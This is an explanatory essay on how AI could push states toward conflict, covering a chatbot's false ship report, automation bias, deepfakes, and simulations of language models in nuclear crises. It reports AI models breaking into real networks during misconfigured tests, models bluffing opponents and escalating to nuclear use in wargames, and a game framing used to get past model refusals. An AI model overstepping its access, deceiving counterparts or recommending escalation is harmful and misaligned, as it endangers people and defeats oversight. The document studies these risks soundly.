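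Even an incident that kills someone does not lead directly to war. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter of regret. The ship incident would have become a war only if the boarding had gone badly and both governments had then kept choosing to escalate.

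The sources support the alarming claim that a chatbot's error nearly caused an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead, which fits the record better than the title of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Biddle also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a long chain of further decisions, and there is no evidence that either government was close to making them.

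The war also created more situations in which such errors could matter. In April the United States began blockading ships that traded with Iran's ports. *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth as saying that the blockade covered "every ship that the U.S. believes meets our criteria". By early May, American forces had boarded at least five vessels, according to AP's *US military boards Iranian-flagged oil tanker suspected of trying to breach blockade*. Because the blockade stops ships based on what analysts believe about them, it depends heavily on how analysts form those beliefs.

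### Why a wrong answer can get so far

Part of the problem is that very few ships carry nuclear components, so even an accurate system for detecting them will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 suspicious ships carry such components, and that a chatbot flags 95% of the guilty ships and 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 95 guilty ships and 999 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. An analyst who knows that the chatbot is "99% accurate" on innocent ships could easily assume that most of its alarms are right.

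A second check with the same accuracy raises the share of correct alarms from 9% to 90% if its errors are independent of the first check's, leaving about 90 guilty ships and 10 innocent ones. If it merely repeats the first check, the share stays at 9%. Using AI to format the report did not test the finding, but made it look as though it had been tested. The calculation supports the traditional practice of comparing several sources, which an AI specialist quoted by Feng recommends.

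The analyst could have gone back to the manifest, but experiments on automation bias suggest why people often don't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch a set of instruments in a simulated cockpit. The instruments were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

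Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Mosier and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). During a simulated flight, the pilots received a false engine fire warning that their other instruments did not support, and they shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing confirming signs that were not there. An analyst with the same bias might sincerely but wrongly report having checked a chatbot's answer.

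Organisations often respond to this by making a person accountable for the AI's output, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although those who felt responsible anyway were more likely to check. In a later experiment with students, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. A general rule that humans are responsible may therefore prevent fewer errors than requiring them to show which evidence they checked.

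In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst, and others received one from an AI system that the researchers described as more or less competent. These participants could then change their answers.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. An armed force that gives its staff chatbots and a short training course might move many of them from mild distrust into the group most likely to over-rely on AI.

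The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, while trained analysts have colleagues and procedures to correct them. The experiment also tested a simple choice between friend and enemy. A chatbot's fluent explanation, with references to secret intelligence, may be more persuasive than a one-word recommendation, or it may give a careful reader more to check.

Automation bias can explain the analyst's mistake but not the commanders', because the commanders did not know they were relying on a chatbot. They trusted a colleague and a familiar format, as commanders must to use intelligence at all. The remedy for them is to label AI output and keep the original evidence attached, so that readers can see how many independent sources support a claim. The Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler reports that different organisations use different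 systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Nobody outside the government can estimate how often a false report leads to military action without knowing how many of these errors there were and how far they got. The Pentagon's push to adopt new models quickly will probably increase the number of reports that contain AI errors. Whether more of those errors lead to military action depends on whether checking also improves.

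Human sources can do as much damage. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq partly with claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which came largely from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented them. Many American leaders already favoured the war, so they had little reason to look for flaws in the evidence. A false report about a rival would be most dangerous when it confirmed what a government already believed. Governments face the same difficulty with false nuclear warnings, but they have minutes instead of hours to check them.

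### When a test breaks into another country's computers

The false report about the ship stayed inside one government until people acted on it, but an AI system with internet access may reach another state without anyone ordering it to.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests, as Biddle recounts. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to conceal what they did.

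In June, one of OpenAI's models entered Australian government servers. The news broke in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, argues that the intrusion raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile acts without a political decision.

Officials have previously suspected a hostile state of an intrusion that no government ordered. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military computers. Some of the activity passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced it to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had been helping them. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq, but the timing shows how easily officials can suspect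 an adversary during a crisis.

Australia was an easy case because it is an American ally. If the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's servers, Chinese investigators might have traced the activity to an American company that works with the Pentagon. The company would have said that a test had gone wrong, and the American government would have said that it had ordered nothing. Both statements could have been true, but China would have expected the same statements after a deliberate operation.

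This is Fearon's problem of private information. An innocent government wants to prove its innocence, but a guilty one has reason to act the same way. The company's records of the test might persuade China, but handing them over could reveal how its models work, and Chinese officials might suspect that the records had been altered. A public history of similar accidents makes the innocent explanation more believable, but it also gives governments a better cover story for real attacks.

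Private ownership makes attribution harder in other areas too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, discusses an incident involving a craft built by Seasats, a small American defence manufacturer with some military contracts. The craft seems to have been operating independently of any military command. Armed forces have traditionally assumed that a government sent any equipment they encounter, because private firms could not afford spy planes or ships. Cheap drones and capable AI models weaken that assumption, but officials may keep acting on it.

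### Would the victim strike back?

A government that wrongly blamed a rival for an AI intrusion would still have to decide how to respond, and past cases suggest it would probably not use armed force.

*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011, and most of it was mild. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on battlefield events in Ukraine and Syria before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, even though both sides in Ukraine were already using force.

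In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had similar effects but used different means. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. The means of attack mattered in itself, not just the limited damage that cyberattacks usually do, so even a harmful intrusion might meet a restrained response.

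*Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), also by Schneider, reviews years of wargames at the US Naval War College. Players often worried that their own cyberattacks would escalate a crisis, yet they seldom used force in response to cyberattacks against them. Real governments have behaved similarly. The United States did not respond with force after discovering in 2015 that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel agency.

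In May 2019, Israel's air force bombed a building in Gaza because, according to the Israeli military, Hamas was using it for cyber operations. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the bombing is weak evidence that a cyberattack can start a war.

These findings are reassuring about an intrusion like the one in Australia. If China found an unfamiliar program on a ministry's servers, it would probably suspect espionage, which governments expect of each other. It could expel diplomats, bring charges or respond with a hack of its own.

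The record should be applied to AI with caution, though, because it consists mostly of operations that governments designed, often to avoid armed retaliation. A model that escapes a test has no such plan behind it. It may enter whatever system seems useful for its task, including one that an experienced state hacker would leave alone for fear of the consequences. Governments that have tolerated their rivals' deliberate cyberattacks may not tolerate an intrusion of this kind.

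The risk also depends on when the intrusion happens. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state often cannot tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, because both require access to the same networks. When tensions are low, the victim can investigate for months. Waiting seems much riskier if the intrusion affects a military command network while two fleets are facing each other, so even an accidental intrusion could lead the victim to launch a preventive strike or raise the alert level of forces already close to fighting.

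Any one error of this kind therefore poses little danger, and most of the danger arises during crises. Developers can reduce it by keeping tests off the public internet and checking that the separation works. They could also agree in advance how to notify a foreign government quickly, including a hostile one. An explanation is more believable if it arrives before the victim finds the intrusion than if it follows an accusation, because a spy would have little reason to volunteer one.

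### Fakes in the fighting between India and Pakistan

Someone without access to secret networks can make and spread a deepfake, a realistic fake recording made with AI. It can reach millions of people before anyone has examined it.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. During the fighting, a deepfake made from footage of an earlier press conference showed the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat reported in *How a Deepfake Video Made it Mainstream* (2025) that the video had received nearly 700,000 views on X and that several Indian news outlets had repeated its claim.

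The fake video could have made restraint harder for Indian leaders by making the Indian public more confident. This would not have required fooling Pakistan's government, which knew what its spokesman had said and which aircraft it had lost. There is no public evidence that the video had this effect. India had started its strikes before it appeared, and both governments accepted a ceasefire on 10 May despite widespread false reports, many of which used old footage or video games instead of AI.

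A fake did reach a senior official a few days later. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* found that the front page behind his claim was fake. The mistake was embarrassing, but the fighting had stopped by then, and Dar was using the page to praise a decision that had already been made.

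In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The story fooled Asif without AI, even though it gave the wrong name for Israel's defence minister, so the quality of a fake may matter less than whether an official wants to believe it.

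### The war on Iran

The 2026 war produced fakes on a larger scale. Soon after it began, false videos showed attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one X user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026). US Central Command replied publicly that the missiles "didn't even come close". A pro-Chinese account shared a fake image of a downed American refuelling plane. Millions of people watched video game footage that supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 being shot down.

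American commanders could contact the carrier to check. Iran's leaders would have had more trouble checking, since a government under heavy bombardment may lose contact with its own forces and have few ways to find out whether its missiles hit. If they had believed the videos, they might have overestimated their chances and fought on when they would otherwise have negotiated. That would be the kind of overconfidence described in the bargaining model, but no public evidence shows that Iranian leaders believed the videos.

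Faked material can fool military staff in tests. In late 2025 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, inserted fakes into realistic scenarios at a NATO experiment. GovConWire reports that experienced war planners were susceptible to them. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and the report gives no figures for how often planners were deceived or how much their plans changed. The experiment makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

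Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. Researchers at University College Cork found in 2023 that some social media users dismissed real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes. In a crisis, a president might record a sincere message promising not to attack, and the other side might dismiss it as fake. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has worried that such doubts could spread to military and civilian leaders and keep them from acting together.

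No AI fake is known to have changed a government's decision to use force, in these two conflicts or any other. Governments rarely explain their decisions fully, so some influence could remain hidden. But in the cases that became public, officials had better information than the people sharing the videos, and the target of a fake could deny it within hours.

### A voice on the telephone

Neither of those defences works against a private call. In November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. *Dawn* reported the following month that Pakistan had put its air force on its highest alert for about a day. India said Mukherjee had not made the call.

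The caller did not use AI, but his call had more effect than any viral deepfake in the later fighting between India and Pakistan. He reached a leader directly, at a moment when the threat was believable, and nobody else could hear the call and question it. Pakistan's alert could have alarmed India, because aircraft preparing to defend can look much like aircraft preparing to attack.

Voice cloning makes it easier to attempt a call impersonating an official. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had contacted at least three foreign ministers through the messaging app Signal. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. There is no sign that the impostor was trying to start a conflict.

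Software that detects fake voices may help, but its makers have to keep up with better fakes. More simply, a leader can end the call and ring back on a line both governments have already agreed to use. This works however good the imitation is, as long as someone on the other side answers.

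## What do language models do when they play national leaders in a crisis?

An officer who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may also ask it what to do about the ship. Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into invented crises to see what advice governments might get. The models play the leaders of rival states or advise those leaders, and the researchers record how far the models escalate the crisis.

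### How a simulated crisis works

Many of these experiments rely on the idea of an escalation ladder, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out in 1965. His ladder had 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Kahn wanted to show that the two sides could stop and bargain at many points along the way. The ladder is also convenient for researchers, who can give each rung a number and measure how far a model escalates.

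The simulation is mostly text. The model receives a prompt describing the country it leads, that country's forces and aims, and events so far. It picks from a menu of actions, and a program works out the consequences. A new prompt then describes the situation at the start of the next turn.

In a 2024 study whose design later work followed, Rivera and colleagues had one language model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. The model chose each country's actions from a list of 27. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the scoring, which ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. It therefore took 30 peaceful steps to offset one nuclear attack, so a few extreme choices could largely determine a model's average.

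All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were nevertheless more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they appeared with most of the models. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. This suggests that ordinary training for public use makes models less aggressive, though it is only one comparison. Researchers still use the design, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, adapts it to measure legal and moral risks as well as escalation.

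We can't tell from Rivera and colleagues' scores whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president while small Chinese militia vessels surrounded an aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the second move, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams of advisers in the same scenario.

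GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts. The models' choices were not always more aggressive than the experts'. The models were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

The models imitated disagreement poorly. A team behaved much the same whether the prompt described its members as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. This is a serious weakness if models are to stand in for a cabinet or a military staff, where one person's objection may stop a bad plan.

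Instructions could also backfire. The president's three priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the prompt, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels, perhaps because the first two goals outweighed the third.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The 2024 studies tested models that are now obsolete, and the comparison with experts did not include a nuclear option. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, invented two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played their leaders over 21 games and 329 turns.

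Payne's ladder had 30 options. The models saw descriptions of them but not the numbers.

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Cease military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
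| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, publicly signaled what it would do, and then chose an action. The action didn't have to match the signal, so models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could see how well the other's recent signals had matched its actions.

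The game also included random accidents. Any nuclear-level choice, even a warning, had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side responsible learned that the escalation was accidental.

The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the winner was decided at a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns.

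| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats against cities | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The wins leave out three games in which a model played itself. The percentages include those games, counting each side separately.

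At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Escalation reached threats against cities in 16 games. The title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) understates this. Both sides gave nuclear warnings in 95% of the games, but nuclear strikes occurred in the same share.

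Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, when the random mechanism moved its choices to the top of the ladder. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After any nuclear-level move, including a warning, the opponent de-escalated about 25% of the time. After a nuclear strike, the share was 14% or 18%, depending on which turns one counts.

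### What changed under a deadline

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. Its median peak on the escalation ladder was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, its median peak rose to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

GPT-5.2's opponents had come to predict that it would show restraint. In one game, Gemini predicted on the nineteenth turn that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an attack on cities. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline, but lost all three when there was one.

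But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, which were about alliances and rising powers. In one deadline game, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and the prompt included the phrase "all options must be considered". A model might escalate after reading this even if it had unlimited time.

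Some evidence suggests that the deadline itself mattered. In earlier rounds, when no deadline was enforced, GPT-5.2 had stayed restrained in the story about striking first. A cleaner test would repeat the same story many times with and without a deadline, changing nothing else. Twelve deadline games, split among three models and four stories, are too few to give reliable rates, but they show that a model that looks safe in one set of tests can behave very differently in another.

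### Why no model gave ground

The menu included eight ways to concede something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing, though a losing model might fight less hard. The mildest action the models chose was to withdraw all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices.

Payne finds this perhaps the most alarming result, but the rules of the game make it less surprising. Any territory one side gained, the other lost. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, which in Fearon's model would leave room for a deal, but territory still decided who won. A concession moved a player closer to defeat and gained the player nothing that counted as success.

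The rules also favoured nuclear strikes in a less obvious way. When the program divided up territory, it gave a threat to destroy cities much less weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models were shown who was gaining territory but not the formula behind it.

The scoring is less likely to explain how the models behaved after accidents. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that a model could tell its opponent about a mistake, but none did, and opponents treated the accidental moves as deliberate. Real governments sometimes have good reason to admit a mistake quickly, even to an enemy. If an AI adviser never suggested doing so, a government could miss one of the simplest ways to stop accidental escalation.

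Claude Sonnet 4 also exploited trust. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear use began, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This was a good way to win the game, but between real governments it would destroy the credibility that each needs to reassure the other.

### The same model in three different tests

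*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) took the idea of a game with a winner much further. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, that was competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and each model decided only the tenth and last. Each model was told that Alpha's leaders expected it to win. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch would bring instant victory with no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

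Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed the weapon by making it far behind, level or far ahead. Each model faced each situation 30 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched at least 83% of the time in every combination of situation and language, even when Alpha was far ahead and the strongest conventional attack would have guaranteed the win. Part of the justification in one of GPT-5.2's answers was that the game did not penalize the launch.

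*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without a winner, which gave very different results. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Eight models had to recommend a course of action. The researchers asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

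Baidu's ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and the Chinese model GLM did so most often, in 23%. A model choosing at random would have done so 40% of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies. It launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's trials but recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark. In Payne's games, it rarely used nuclear weapons without a deadline and always used them with one. DeepSeek V3.2 also launched far more often in Touchent's game than it recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The rates differ because the studies gave the models different tasks, so a single percentage for how often AI uses nuclear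 weapons is almost meaningless.

People also fire nuclear missiles in computer games, which doesn't show what they would do as president. Touchent presented the choice as a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game framing makes the high launch rates weaker evidence of how these models would answer an official who was asking seriously.

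A president knows whether a crisis is real or a game, but a language model can judge only from the text it is given. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, models treated real networks as part of a simulation. Military staff also use wargames to prepare real plans, so even a model that correctly identifies a wargame could influence a war. The contrast between the tests is reassuring only if the people who write the prompts know how much their wording affects the results.

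### Small changes in the question

In the benchmark, when a model was asked the same escalation question five times in identical words, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time someone asks it a particular question. If five officers ask separately, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) that at least one will get that recommendation. That officer may not know that the others got milder advice. Asking several times could reveal that the answers vary, but a hurried staff may ask only once.

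Consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers. But it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

The country mattered more than the wording. Averaged across the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the models advised North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference could be sensible, because countries have different forces and policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a model could also have absorbed a stereotype, which would be dangerous in a system used to predict what an enemy will do. An analyst who asked how North Korea would respond might get an exaggerated prediction of its aggression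 and recommend striking first.

An earlier benchmark from the same research group found the opposite tendency. Elbaum and Panter report that the models it tested were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That study used different models and covered foreign policy more broadly, so both results can be right. Neither reliably predicts how the next model will treat a particular country.

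Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. GPT-5.2's behavior changed far more in Payne's deadline games, which suggests that frightening language alone did not cause that change and that the deadline, the scoring or the long exchange with an opponent also mattered.

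Touchent found a much larger effect from language.

| Model | Far behind: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Far ahead: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The figures are the shares of trials in which the model launched. Using Japanese made some models launch less often, but only those that did not always launch in English in at least some situations. Models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese.

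In a further test, with Alpha far ahead, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Claude Opus's translations of the prompts might have affected the main results, but this comparison used the same English prompt in both cases.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of their victims more, and that models pick this up in training. Claude's Japanese answers mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, which the prompt had not brought up. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's behavior barely changed in Japanese.

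In the same test, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English trials when it had no instruction about the language of reasoning. Telling it to write its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised the figure to 93%. An official would have no reason to expect this instruction to make nuclear war more likely, because it is unrelated to the crisis. Yet it changed the result almost as much as switching the reasoning to Japanese did.

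### Can a better prompt solve the problem?

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, others should be able to make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter tested this by having Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, play Rivera and colleagues' game. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and ran each version ten times.

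At the ordinary temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 cut the score by 48%, to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57%, to 2.76. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

Nuclear actions disappeared under the de-escalation prompt, but they were already rare without it. They averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six out of roughly 2,500 actions across eight countries and ten games. If most of those six came from one or two games, their absence from another ten games could be partly luck.

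Lower temperature probably helped because the model's most likely choices were peaceful, and less randomness meant fewer exceptions. But if a model's most likely answer is to launch, as GPT-5.2's was in Touchent's game, lowering the temperature should make it launch even more often.

The de-escalation prompt is more promising, but its result partly reflects the model following instructions. The score measured how peaceful a country was, not whether it achieved its aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter accept that some escalation is desirable in a real conflict and that a model's advice should match its user's needs. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a careful user can make one small model much less aggressive. A careless or hawkish user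 could presumably make it more aggressive just as easily.

Changing the answer choices can help too. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. In the arms control questions, 14 of 24 answers were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original choices allowed only cooperating or refusing, which could make a model's conditional advice look more hostile than it was. In the escalation questions, 12 of 64 answers were "none of the above", so the problem was smaller there.

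### What the models learned from strategists

Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly to these experiments in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between models produces data about models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a war between today's governments. The objection is weaker if the aim is to find out what advice a model would give, because that requires data about models.

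They also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Much of the classic writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice many of their doubts only in private. A model trained on public text would learn from the threats but not from those private doubts.

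This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why models differ, since they probably all learned from much of the same strategic writing. Later training may account for some of the differences. Payne suspects that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until the pressure became great enough. That would fit the finding that the GPT-4 version without such training was more aggressive. Outsiders can't test this properly because companies don't publish enough about how they train their models.

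### Playing a leader and advising one

In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect immediately and nobody could overrule it. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". Payne is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

A human leader can reject bad advice, so the rates of nuclear use in the games almost certainly overstate what would happen if the same models were only advisers. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, would reduce that difference. Even advice that leaders reject can influence them. If a model lists a nuclear threat among four options, a conventional strike may start to look moderate. Jensen and colleagues worry that decision-support systems that offer nuclear threats as readily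 as the models did in the games could help make such threats seem normal.

None of these experiments measured how a model's advice influences the people who receive it. Lamparth and colleagues had human and simulated advisers play separately, so nobody in their study had to decide whether to trust a model. Touchent's study and the benchmark ended once the model had given its advice. A military product may also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave quite differently from the public model it is built on.

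The age of the models adds to the uncertainty. Developers have since replaced all the models in Payne's tournament. Even the benchmark, published in August 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Touchent had already tested the newer Sonnet 4.6 in March. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English trials when the two sides were level. Because each version faced a different test, these results don't show whether newer models are calmer. Testing for a trend would require running the same set of crises on every new release.

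Measuring how a model's advice affects leaders would require human players. Researchers could randomly give some teams of experienced officials a model's advice and others none, then compare how far the teams escalate. CSIS randomly varied information about a rival's AI in the same way in 2023. Researchers could also vary the advice to see whether a nuclear recommendation makes people more aggressive or unwilling to use the model at all.

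## Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways besides bad advice from a language model. A government might fear that AI had exposed its missiles to attack, and fire them while it still could. An AI-assisted warning system might report an attack that was not happening. A government might also let a machine decide when to retaliate, so that its enemies would believe its threats.

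### Why a vulnerable arsenal is dangerous

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, depends on weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy first. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, and modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy them. The major nuclear powers therefore keep many of their weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also use launchers that move by road.

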